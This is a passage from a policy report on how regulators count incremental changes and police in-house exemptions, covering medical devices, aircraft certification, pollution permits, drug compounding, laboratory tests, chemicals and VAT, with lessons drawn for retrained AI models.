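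Critics call this predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang, 2023) traced the chain of predicates behind the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that FDA cleared in 2009. The researchers found a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories, including forceps, ultrasonic scalpels and a 1981 system for freezing tissue. They concluded that manufacturers can use the 510(k) process to combine features of several familiar devices into a new type of device. However, they inferred this from FDA's product categories rather than from detailed technical comparisons, and they thought that the manufacturer had probably done additional testing. The network shows how far the technology moved, but it isn't evidence that the robot was unsafe.

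The ASR XL, a hip implant sold by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, is a clearer case of harm. It had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predicates back over five decades. According to Lefkovich and colleagues' summary of that paper, the implant combined three characteristics that FDA had accepted in different predicates. Because each characteristic had a precedent, the combination reached patients without a clinical trial.

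The metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles into patients' bodies. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, Australia's joint replacement registry reported in 2007 that unusually many patients with ASR implants needed repeat surgery. DePuy did not recall the implants until 2010 (*Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*). A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by reviewing a retrained model and new tools separately and never testing them together.

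The original evidence can also be hard to find. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before the current device law took effect in 1976, had 183. FDA's website had no safety data for the two oldest meshes and no summaries for six others. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and they contained no clinical data. FDA may have had more evidence in its files, but outsiders could not check it.

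#### What recalls show about the 510(k) route

Devices cleared through 510(k) made up a smaller share of the most serious American recalls than of the devices FDA let onto the market, though critics of 510(k) often cite recalls as evidence against it. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared through 510(k). Government figures in the same review imply that 510(k) accounted for about 94% of FDA's clearances and approvals from 2003 to 2007, even counting supplements to existing approvals.

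*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, found a similar pattern. Within nine years, manufacturers had recalled 12.6% of the devices cleared through 510(k), compared with 32.0% of those with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. Premarket approval covers the devices most likely to kill a patient if they fail, so these figures don't show that the lighter 510(k) review works better.

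A better test is whether faults pass from predicates to their descendants. Lefkovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate. Kadakia and colleagues found in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) that a device was about six times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind if its predicate had had one. Part of the link is probably unrelated to the 510(k) process, since an infusion pump's predicate is usually another infusion pump, and infusion pumps share many hazards. But the finding undermines the assumption that similarity to a marketed device is good evidence of safety.

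### Approving future software changes in advance

Requiring a new clearance for each significant change is awkward when a manufacturer expects to retrain its medical software regularly. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

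FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) asks for a detailed description of each planned modification and a protocol for carrying it out. The manufacturer also has to assess the plan's benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the modifications. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from additional hospitals. The protocol could require the new version to detect at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than the reviewed version. If a retrained version found only 92%, the company could not release it under the plan. The company would also need to go back to the ordinary rules if it wanted the software to detect a different disease.

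This approach limits drift better than ordinary clearance does, because even a long series of permitted changes has to stay within limits FDA has already seen. The 2022 law also prevents the changes from becoming a new starting point for other devices. A company that uses the software as a predicate must compare its device with the version FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan.

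Change control plans depend on knowing in advance what will change and how to test it. That is realistic for software with one task and a measurable error rate. A developer of a general-purpose model could plan for higher scores on known tests, but it could not write a protocol for an ability that nobody had thought to test. The plans are also too recent to judge from recall data whether they work.

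### Aircraft that keep their original certificate

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the government's approval of a design, before it can sell the aircraft. When it develops a new version, it usually asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to amend the existing certificate. This can save a lot of work, because parts of the new version may have to meet only the safety standards that applied to the original.

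By 2000, this had become the usual way to develop aircraft. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. The agency responded with what is now called the changed product rule. An early circular on how to apply it, the FAA's *AC 21.101-1*, warned that individually modest updates can together amount to a significant change, or to one so large that the aircraft needs a new certificate.

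The current text of eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer can use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that meeting the new standards would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA considers it together with all previous relevant design changes. FAA's *AC 21.101-1* (2003) counted the changes made since the then-latest standards were last applied.

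Parts of the aircraft that a change doesn't affect can keep their old standards, however large the change is. The FAA made this explicit in 2012, when it replaced the words "changed product" in the rule with "change and areas affected by the change". In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA explained that it had never meant manufacturers to recertify the whole product. This saves pointless work, but it makes safety depend on correctly identifying what a change affects.

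A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*, requires a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the manufacturer must show again that substantially the whole aircraft complies. The entire aircraft then has to meet current standards.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the type certificate that the first 737 received in December 1967, despite nearly 50 years of changes to the aircraft. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher. These changes affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

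MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused it to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, so that the system would also work at low speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA engineers said they had not known about this change. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical to bring the crew's warning system up to current standards. In both crashes, the pilots had to make sense of several warnings at once.

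A new certificate might have prevented the crashes. It would probably have required a modern warning system, which might have helped the pilots. But reviewers could still have underestimated MCAS, because they had incomplete information about it and did not thoroughly examine it as part of the whole aircraft. The case is stronger evidence for examining how a change interacts with the rest of the product than for requiring a new certificate after a certain number of changes.

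#### The reform of 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), the act required the FAA to consider a time limit after which nobody could amend a type certificate. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, studied the idea for the FAA and recommended against it after weighing its costs and benefits. It suggested identifying the standards most important for safety and allowing less negotiation over those. An international group of regulators reached a similar conclusion.

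The regulators proposed deciding whether a changed aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing it with a fixed reference, the design that first received the certificate. A later version could replace that design as the reference only if the whole aircraft met all the standards then in force, without exceptions. Most of the regulators also wanted to abolish the exception for impractical standards, but a few worried that their legal systems would make this difficult.

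An FAA advisory committee, with members mainly from industry, then worked out how to count changes. FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) gives an example in which a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft and raises its maximum weight by 9%, then installs new cockpit displays, and later adds another 10% to the weight. The last version is only 10% heavier than the one before it. But the manufacturer has not updated the standards for the aircraft's structure and handling since the original design, so the committee would count an increase of 19%. The new displays don't restart the count, because they have nothing to do with weight.

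This method keeps a separate history for each area of the design. An AI regulator could do the same by comparing a model's biological abilities with those of the last version that had a full biological review, even if the developer had since obtained a cyber review.

The committee was much less willing to use a single number to decide when an aircraft needs a new certificate. It listed five key characteristics: layout, structure, main systems, type of propulsion, and thrust or weight. A change to a large aircraft would require a new certificate if it affected at least three of them. Increasing thrust or weight by more than 45% would count as affecting one characteristic, as would lengthening the fuselage by more than 40%.

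Past projects give some support for this approach. The committee found that one Cessna business jet had gained up to 87% in weight or thrust without needing substantially complete recertification, while Airbus's single-aisle aircraft had gained about 30%. The committee had difficulty saying how much more either design could gain before needing a new certificate, but concluded that the limit would differ widely between products. A single percentage would therefore be too strict for some aircraft or too lenient for others, and a single limit on retraining compute would have the same problem. But manufacturers have a financial interest in the committee's conclusion, and past decisions to amend a certificate don't prove that amending it was right.

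Most of the committee opposed the fixed reference itself. They argued that it would discourage manufacturers from improving existing aircraft, and pointed out that many designs were already near or beyond the proposed limits. The committee therefore asked for exemptions, including a five-year transition period and a category for "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". That category is so broad that the agency could waive the limit whenever a manufacturer made a persuasive commercial case.

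The reform has moved slowly. A 2024 law gave the FAA three years to publish a final rule, according to a paper on aircraft certification from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024). The law also required public notice before the FAA could accept that current standards were impractical for a significant design change. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA was aiming for the end of 2025 for the rule update. In July 2026, however, the committee was still making recommendations about definitions in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

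Some of these definitions could weaken the rule. The committee would require a new certificate only if the manufacturer could reuse little or none of its existing evidence of compliance. It also wants the FAA to stop considering how far safety standards have advanced when it decides whether a change is significant. The committee simplified an earlier definition after regulators objected that fewer changes would probably count as significant under it.

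### Old factories and new emissions

Since 1977, American air pollution law has required companies to get a permit before building a large new source of pollution, and usually to install modern pollution controls. Plants that already existed were exempt until their owners modified them. This programme, New Source Review, therefore needs rules for distinguishing a modification from ordinary upkeep and for adding up a plant's changes.

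A modification needs a full review if it causes a significant increase in emissions. For sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, the usual limit is 40 tons a year. The operator first calculates the increase from the project alone. If that reaches 40 tons, the operator can use a second step, called netting, to add up other increases and decreases at the plant over a period that begins five years before construction.

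Suppose a new boiler would add 45 tons a year, but over the past four years the plant has closed another boiler that emitted 20 tons and made a small change that added 10. The net increase is 35 tons, so the project doesn't need a full review. But if the plant carries out three unrelated projects that each add 39 tons, none reaches the second step, and emissions rise by 117 tons without a review, even if all three take place within five years. Netting applies only to projects that have already exceeded the limit, so it can only remove projects from review.

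EPA adds together substantially related projects to keep operators from splitting one project into several. Under a policy from 2009 that took effect in 2018, officials look for technical or economic links, such as one change that would make little sense without the other. They presume projects more than three years apart are separate. The test for links resembles those that tax courts use to join the steps of one plan, and it has the same limitation that projects each worth doing alone usually count separately.

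Operators can also choose the most favourable reference version. An industrial plant can measure an increase against its average emissions in any two consecutive years of the previous ten, while power plants can look back five years. A factory that emitted 500 tons a year in its busiest period but now emits 400 could therefore carry out a project that raised emissions to 539 tons, and the law would treat this as an increase of 39 tons rather than 139. The purpose of this flexibility is to avoid penalising a factory for a recession.

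Whether a rule catches a change also depends on what the rule measures. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp.* (2007), a power company had replaced worn parts so that its coal plants could run for more hours. The plants emitted no more pollution per hour, but the extra hours could increase the yearly total. The company argued that only the hourly rate counted, but the Supreme Court rejected an interpretation of EPA's rules that would have required an hourly test. An AI law would have a similar gap if it compared each training run with a threshold, instead of the total across runs.

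Operators make these calculations themselves before construction. If they find no significant increase, they generally proceed without a full review. In 1999, the government began suing power companies over work they had treated as exempt, some of it done many years earlier. By then, it was harder to establish what the operators had expected, and the plants had been polluting in the meantime.

#### When does maintenance amount to rebuilding?

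EPA exempts routine maintenance, repair and replacement from review. Without this exemption, if replacing a leaking pipe allowed a plant to run more, the operator might need a review first. But an operator can rebuild an old plant through a long series of repairs and never install modern pollution controls.

Officials decide whether work is routine by considering its nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. In the leading case, Wisconsin Electric Power Company planned to replace major components at its ageing Port Washington coal plant and keep it running long past its expected retirement. In 1990, a federal appeals court agreed with EPA that the work was not routine. Companies complained that a test with five factors and no fixed limits made it hard to know in advance what was allowed.

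In 2003, EPA tried to set a clear threshold with its equipment-replacement rule. An operator could replace parts with similar ones if the work cost no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole production unit and did not change the unit's basic design. If a new unit would cost $1 billion, each project could cost up to $200 million, so five unrelated projects could in principle cost as much as a new unit.

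EPA's rule exempted changes that cost less than a fifth of the unit's value, but a federal appeals court suspended it before it took effect and struck it down in 2006. The law defines a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions, and the court held that EPA could not exempt changes on the basis of their cost in this way. The decision shows that an agency cannot create a generous exemption if the legislature has used broad words, though it does not mean that percentage limits are always a bad idea. It also shows that a limit on cost can miss the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Replacing a cheap part may let a plant emit far more, just as a small amount of retraining may greatly improve a model.

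New Source Review has also discouraged some useful changes. In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004), List, Millimet and McHone studied factories in New York State from 1980 to 1990. They found that the programme led owners to modify their plants less often but did little to make them close old, dirty ones. An owner who faces a full review only when upgrading a plant has a reason to keep outdated equipment. A strict rule on retraining could similarly encourage a developer to leave a known fault in a model.

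#### Relaxing the limit that kept a plant exempt

New Source Review has a better-designed rule for plants that stay below the threshold for a full review because the operator accepted an enforceable limit, such as a maximum number of operating hours. If the operator later has the limit relaxed and the plant crosses the threshold solely for that reason, the plant must undergo review as though construction had not yet begun.

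Many kinds of new plants need a full review if they can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A factory that could emit 300 tons by running day and night might avoid that review by accepting shorter hours that keep it at 240. If the owner asks three years later to run it all night, officials review the whole factory, not just the additional 60 tons. The owner may then have to add pollution controls to a finished building, which usually costs more than including them from the start.

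This rule removes most of the benefit of getting a plant built under a temporary promise. Officials do not have to prove that the owner planned to break the promise, and the rule applies no matter how much time has passed. It works because the original limit is written down and enforceable, so everyone can tell when it changes. The rule could suit an AI model that was exempt because its developer had agreed to restrict its use. It would not help with a model that grew by many small steps, because there would be no earlier promise to relax.

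### Splitting construction projects in Europe

In the European Union, public authorities must assess the environmental effects of certain projects before permitting them. Large projects such as motorways always need an assessment. For many others, governments can set thresholds or decide case by case whether to require one.

Ireland exempted several types of project from environmental assessment if they fell below a size threshold, which for peat extraction was 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that these thresholds were unlawful, because a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place and several small projects can together do as much damage as a large one. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although companies had mechanised and greatly expanded extraction. The court held that governments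 must prevent developers from defeating the law's purpose by splitting projects.

The court applied the same principle to a city in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (C-142/07) in 2008. Madrid had divided the reconstruction of its M-30 ring road into separate projects for different sections. The judges said that authorities must consider the cumulative effect of such projects, and left a Spanish court to decide whether these ones should be considered together. The principle applies if the combined work is likely to have significant effects, even without proof that the city divided it to avoid an assessment.

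This approach is flexible, with no percentage to stay below and no fixed period to wait out. But it leaves uncertainty about which projects belong together, especially if different companies build them years apart. Enforcement can also come too late. Madrid had opened the main new tunnels in 2007, before the ruling, so an assessment could no longer influence their design.

European authorities can consider nearby building projects together because builders usually need permission even for small ones, which gives officials a record of the work. AI regulators lack such a record because developers normally need no permission to retrain a model. A regulator with a duty to consider cumulative effects would first have to find out what had changed.

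### How reference versions and time limits compare

| Regime | Reference version | Period for adding up changes | Who decides first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, 510(k) | The version FDA last cleared | Until the next clearance | Manufacturer | Each clearance relies on similarity to an older device, so designs drift |
| Medical software with a change control plan | The reviewed version and the limits in its plan | As long as the plan applies | FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer checks each change against it | The manufacturer must foresee the changes and know how to test them |
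| Aircraft, significant changes | For each affected area, the last version that met the latest standards | No fixed limit | FAA, based on the manufacturer's application | Exceptions preserve old standards, and reviewers can miss interactions |
| Aircraft, new certificate | Unclear in practice; regulators propose the original design | No fixed limit | FAA, based on the manufacturer's application | Manufacturers can amend a certificate for decades |
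| New Source Review | Average emissions in two years that the operator chooses | Five years for netting; related projects count together | Operator | Small unrelated increases do not add up |
| EU environmental assessment | The environment without the combined projects | No fixed limit | Public authority | Courts may rule after construction is complete |

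## How do other regimes police exemptions for in-house use?

Aircraft makers and most device manufacturers go through a regulator because they want to sell their products. Pharmacies, laboratories, hospitals and chemical companies also make things for their own use or for people they serve directly, and the law often exempts these from review. The reasons are similar to those for exempting AI models deployed internally. Fewer people face the risk, and the maker's experts are on hand if something goes wrong. Both reasons weaken as the activity grows, so a good exemption needs conditions that end it before they no longer justify it.

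### Pharmacies that worked like drug factories

Compounding means preparing a medicine for a particular patient, for example by leaving out a dye that causes an allergy or turning a tablet into a liquid for a child. Nobody could run a clinical trial for one patient's prescription, so section 503A of the American drug law exempts compounding pharmacies from FDA approval. It also exempts them from the manufacturing standards for drug factories, such as those for sterile production.

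FDA's *FD&C Act Provisions that Apply to Human Drug Compounding* sets out the conditions for the Section 503A exemption. The pharmacist needs a prescription for an identified patient but can prepare limited quantities in advance. The pharmacy can't regularly or in inordinate amounts make what are essentially copies of drugs already on sale. It can send no more than 5% of its products to other states unless its own state has signed an agreement with FDA, but FDA has put off enforcing this limit. Section 503A doesn't require pharmacies to register with FDA or report side effects.

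The New England Compounding Center (NECC) in Massachusetts had a pharmacy licence but supplied clinics across the country. In 2012, it distributed more than 17,000 vials of a steroid from three contaminated lots, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Doctors injected the drug, mostly near the spine to relieve back pain, and fungus in the vials caused meningitis and other infections. By October 2013, 751 people had fallen ill and 64 of them had died, according to the US public health agency CDC (2013).

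In *Notes from the Field*, McCotter, Smith and colleagues later put the total at 753 cases, and Akin Gump gives 76 deaths. The higher death count may reflect a longer follow-up. It is also unclear how many of the patients died of their infections. McCotter and colleagues describe a follow-up study of 455 patients, in which 35 had died within a year of diagnosis, 24 of them from their infections.

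The prescription rule should have kept NECC small, because a pharmacy that needs a patient's name for every vial can't easily ship thousands of vials. But NECC took bulk orders and, as prosecutors later showed, covered some of them with fake patient names, including those of celebrities. State officials, who were mainly responsible for overseeing pharmacies, did not stop it. FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006 but was unsure of its powers, because the Supreme Court had struck down section 503A's advertising restrictions in 2002 and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest of the section was still valid.

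Congress settled that dispute in 2013 by deleting the advertising restrictions. It otherwise left section 503A intact and created a second, voluntary category for larger compounders, called outsourcing facilities, according to FDA's *Compounding Laws and Policies*. These facilities can make sterile drugs without a prescription for each patient and sell them in any state. In return, they must register with FDA, follow the manufacturing standards, report side effects and label their products as compounded drugs. FDA's *Information for Outsourcing Facilities* adds that a facility means a single address, so a company cannot register one well-run site and produce drugs at another.

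Outsourcing facilities still don't need FDA approval for each drug. This is a sensible compromise because contamination, not an untested formula, made NECC's patients ill, and manufacturing standards address contamination directly.

The reform's weakness is that compounders choose whether to register. A pharmacy that breaks the conditions of section 503A without registering has to meet all the rules for ordinary drugs, including approval. That is a severe consequence, but FDA can enforce it only if someone notices the violation, and an unregistered pharmacy might not send the agency any reports. According to Akin Gump, the law's sponsors called it a market-based approach, presumably because they expected hospitals to prefer registered suppliers.

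The limit on copies also has a gap, because compounders may copy a drug that is in shortage. Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells for weight loss as Wegovy, was in shortage from 2022 until early 2025. Compounders made copies for online clinics on a scale largely unrelated to patients' individual needs. After FDA declared the shortage over, some sellers offered slightly different doses and argued that these were personalised medicines, not copies.

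### How laboratory tests outgrew their exemption

Congress gave FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976, but the agency chose not to enforce most of the rules against laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) explains that such tests were mostly low-volume at the time. Specialists ran them by hand, often for patients in the same hospital, and many were for rare diseases or closely resembled standard tests.

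FDA did not make these circumstances conditions of the exemption. A laboratory didn't have to stay small, serve local patients or register its tests with FDA, so it could grow without losing the exemption. By 2024, large companies were accepting samples from across the country, testing them in very high volumes and selling results that guided cancer treatment. The requirement that a test be designed, made and used in a single laboratory did little to limit growth, because samples are easy to mail. FDA was also concerned that some companies claimed the exemption for tests that didn't meet this requirement.

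Theranos, the blood-testing company, offered most of its tests this way. Laboratories have a separate federal supervisor, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, but its inspectors found serious faults at Theranos only after patients had relied on its test results. The company then withdrew two years of results from its own testing device.

Laboratories did not have to list their tests or report faults to FDA, so the agency also missed problems that several tests might share. FDA discovered from manufacturers' reports that high doses of biotin, a common food supplement, made certain tests inaccurate. Manufacturers redesigned the affected tests in FDA's database. Laboratory-developed tests were not in the database, so FDA could not tell which of them had the same fault, and laboratories may still be using some of the faulty ones.

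FDA's 2024 rule would have ended the general exemption over four years. FDA planned to remain lenient towards several groups of tests, including those already in use, those that New York State had approved, and those that resembled the simple tests of 1976. It estimated annual benefits of $3.51 billion and costs of $1.29 billion, but its estimates went as low as $0.99 billion for benefits and as high as $3.56 billion for costs, so a net loss was possible.

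Laboratory groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck down the rule in March 2025. *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, by Papagiannopoulos, summarises his reasoning. The law gives FDA power over devices, which Jordan took to mean physical products, and he considered a laboratory test a professional service. For example, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray is a service, even though the X-ray machine is a device. Congress had passed a separate law on laboratory quality in 1988, which Jordan thought would have been largely pointless if FDA already had authority over the tests.

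FDA's long leniency weakened its case. If the tests had always been devices, Jordan reasoned, tens of thousands of professionals had been breaking the law for decades, protected only by FDA's choice not to enforce it. He found this implausible. The government did not appeal, and FDA rescinded the rule in September 2025.

The laboratories also pointed out that they already faced regular inspections and had to pass proficiency tests several times a year, and that they had developed important tests themselves, including those for the BRCA mutations that raise the risk of breast cancer. FDA conceded that the rule's costs could leave them less to spend on new tests. But according to Papagiannopoulos, no federal rule now requires most laboratory-developed tests to be clinically valid, meaning that the result accurately identifies or predicts a patient's condition. A laboratory can therefore sell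 a test that measures a substance accurately but is of no use to doctors.

Jordan's distinction between products and services could matter for AI too. A company could keep its best model in-house and sell only what the model produces, such as research results or code. A law that applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model might never cover this one, however many people relied on its output.

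### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

European hospitals once had a similarly loose exemption. Under older EU directives, according to the British medicines regulator MHRA, a device that a hospital made and used itself did not count as put into service, so the directives placed no duties on the hospital. Such devices now count as put into service under Article 5(4) of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021 and is reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*. Article 5(5) then exempts them from most of the regulation if the hospital meets certain conditions.

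A hospital that fails any of the exemption's conditions has to follow the full rules. Even an exempt hospital must meet the relevant basic safety requirements. To qualify, it must make and use the device under a quality management system, keep from transferring it to another legal entity, and justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs well enough. *MDCG 2023-1* (2023), the Medical Device Coordination Group's official guidance, specifies that production must be on a non-industrial scale.

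A parallel regulation sets much the same conditions for laboratory tests. According to QbD Group, a consultancy, they include a public declaration, incident reports and openness to inspection. Irish hospitals and laboratories can notify their regulator, HPRA, that they make in-house devices. European officials can therefore find out about in-house tests in ways that FDA could not, although a hospital that disclosed nothing might still go unnoticed.

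The condition about equivalent devices ties the exemption to its purpose, because a hospital loses its justification for making its own device once a company begins to sell one that meets the same need. But the hospital may then have to replace a cheap test it has used safely for years with an expensive commercial one. The regulation also does not define "industrial scale", so a hospital that gradually makes more devices has to judge for itself when it has reached that point, much as AI developers in California must decide when their internal use has become "extensive".

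The ban on transfers is easier to apply to software. Great Britain did not adopt the 2021 regulation, and *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* gives only two conditions for diagnostic devices: the hospital must use the device on its own premises or close by, and must not transfer it to another legal entity. In one of the government's *Illustrative examples*, a hospital writes a program that calculates antibiotic doses, and the program is exempt because only the hospital's own staff use it, on site. In another, the hospital has to follow the full rules because members of an outside organisation in the same building use its software.

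But a ban on transfers limits who can use something, not how much they use it. A hospital trust with a dozen sites or a technology company with 100,000 employees can be a single legal entity. If two hospitals merged, they could share software that the ban had stopped them from sharing before the merger.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the conditions as part of a wider reform. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports that an official evaluation concluded that the current rules caused unnecessary costs and delays in getting devices to patients. The proposal would remove the condition about equivalent devices, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. It would also let a hospital or laboratory pass its device to another health institution.

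The proposed text for laboratory tests, which LabMed sets beside the current one, is narrower than the removal of the ban that the journal describes. It would allow a transfer only if it was justified by public health or patient safety, or by a public health emergency. Both institutions would have to keep track of the device, and the recipient would have to report incidents to the sender. Officials could then trace a faulty device, but it could still reach many hospitals through a series of transfers that each had a good justification.

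### Chemicals for research and in small volumes

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must normally notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, so that the agency can assess the risks. The act exempts small quantities that a company makes solely for research, including research to develop a product. "Small" has no fixed limit and means no more than the research reasonably needs.

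Two other conditions make up for the lack of a number. A technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. The company must also warn everyone who works with it about any health risk it has reason to believe exists, for example through labels, notices or letters. These warnings protect the people closest to the danger without delaying the research. They also inform people outside management about the danger, which would be useful in an AI company too.

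A company doesn't have to ask EPA before using the research exemption. It must document its warnings and keep fuller records once it makes more than 100 kilograms of a substance in a year. An inspector can use these records to check whether the amounts fit the research, but EPA may not know which laboratories to inspect.

The research exemption generally ends if the company puts any of the substance to another commercial use. This is much stricter than a test based on the substance's main use. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would lose the research exemption for an experimental model once the model began writing code for the developer's products, even if it was still used mostly for research.

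The low-volume exemption lets a company produce up to 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year for commercial use or sale. The company applies to EPA, which aims to decide within 30 days. Until January 2025, a company could start production if EPA had not objected within those 30 days, but it now has to wait for approval. It must keep production records and keep to the uses and protective measures described in its application. It must go through the full procedure before exceeding the limit.

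If another company applies for its own 10,000-kilogram allowance to make the same substance, EPA considers the risk from all the companies' production together. The EU's guidelines on downstream modifiers of AI models have no comparable way to add up the work of unrelated companies.

Weight is a crude measure of danger, because some chemicals do harm in tiny quantities or remain in the environment for decades. In December 2024, EPA therefore made PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, ineligible for the low-volume exemption. Such exclusions make a volume limit work better, but officials must already know which substances to exclude.

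### Taxing what a business makes for itself

VAT rules can also tax in-house work as if the business had sold it to itself, which is called self-supply. This can make in-house work less attractive, mainly for businesses such as banks, which can reclaim little of the VAT they pay because most of their services are exempt.

Suppose a bank cannot reclaim VAT and needs building work worth £1 million. A contractor would add £200,000 in VAT. If the bank employs its own builders instead, it pays no VAT on their wages and £80,000 on £400,000 of materials. It saves £120,000 in tax even if its builders are no more efficient than the contractor's.

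British law removes this saving for certain construction work worth £100,000 or more. The bank must charge itself £200,000 in VAT, based on the market value of the work. It can reclaim the £80,000 in VAT on materials because it used them for work that is now taxable, so it pays the same VAT as if it had hired the contractor. A carmaker that keeps one of its own cars for its business can face a similar charge. EU law lets governments tax self-supply, but only where the business could not have reclaimed all the VAT if it had bought the same thing from someone else.

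Officials do not have to ask why the bank employed its own builders, since doing so gives it no tax advantage. But they do have to estimate a market value for work that nobody sold, which can be hard. The £100,000 threshold also gives businesses a reason to keep projects just below it.

The equivalent for AI would be to require the same review before serious internal use as before release, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. But equal treatment is a heavier burden here than in taxation, because a developer that needs a review may have to wait for it, while a bank that pays VAT on its own building work can still start the work on time.

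### Which conditions are hardest to outgrow?

| Exemption | Limit on scale | Limit on who or where | What officials can learn | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional compounding | A prescription for each patient | Licensed pharmacist or doctor | Little at federal level without an inspection | Bulk supply without prescriptions, or regular copying |
| Outsourcing facilities | None | One registered address | Registration and side-effect reports | Breaking the conditions |
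| Laboratory-developed tests | None | One laboratory, loosely applied | No list of tests at FDA | Nothing in practice |
| EU in-house devices | Below industrial scale | One legal entity | Public declaration and incident reports | Transfer, industrial scale or an equivalent product |
| Research chemicals | What the research needs | Qualified supervisor | Company records on inspection | Any other commercial use, with few exceptions |
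| Low-volume chemicals | 10,000 kg a year | Uses named in the application | Application and production records | Exceeding the limit or breaking the terms |
| VAT self-supply (UK construction) | £100,000 | None | Tax returns | Reaching the threshold |

Limits on location did the least to keep exempt activity small, because a company could run a national business from one laboratory. An AI developer can likewise serve thousands of employees, or run thousands of agents, from one data centre. A limit on scale is more useful, but officials need a way to check it against something other than the company's own paperwork, as NECC's false prescriptions show.

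Officials can't enforce the other conditions against businesses they don't know about, so registration is useful even though it does not limit growth. It is also less burdensome than review. The FDA could have required laboratories to list their tests decades before it tried to review them, although Jordan's reasoning suggests that even this would have needed a new law.

This comparison probably makes the chemical and European rules look better than they are. Investigators examined NECC closely because people died, but nobody has measured how often hospitals exceed the undefined limit on industrial-scale production or how often companies misuse the research exemption. There is stronger evidence that waiting makes an exemption harder to end. When FDA tried to end the exemption for laboratory-developed tests, it estimated that 1,181 laboratories were already offering about 79,000 of them. Patients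 depended on many of these tests, and the industry had the money and motive to fight the rule in court.

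## Which designs would work for counting retraining?

Tax officials add up sales, aviation regulators add up design changes, and environmental regulators add up tons of pollution. Whether similar rules would work for a model that its developer keeps retraining depends on four conditions.

Officials must be able to measure whatever the rule limits. They can measure training compute if the developer keeps good logs, but capability is much harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee said the tests had significantly understated what the model could do, though not by enough to make a dangerous model likely.

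Officials must also be able to trace a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models that supplied its parameters or training data. Lineage doesn't always run in a straight line. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher for V3. A useful record would therefore have to list all of a model's parents, including its teachers.

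The third condition is that officials can identify related parties, so that several companies can't each use a separate allowance on the same model. The fourth is that reviews are fast enough to keep up with new versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a target of about a month for a full assessment and the decision that followed. If reviews take that long, a rule that requires a decision on every version cannot work for a model that changes daily.

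### A year of monthly updates

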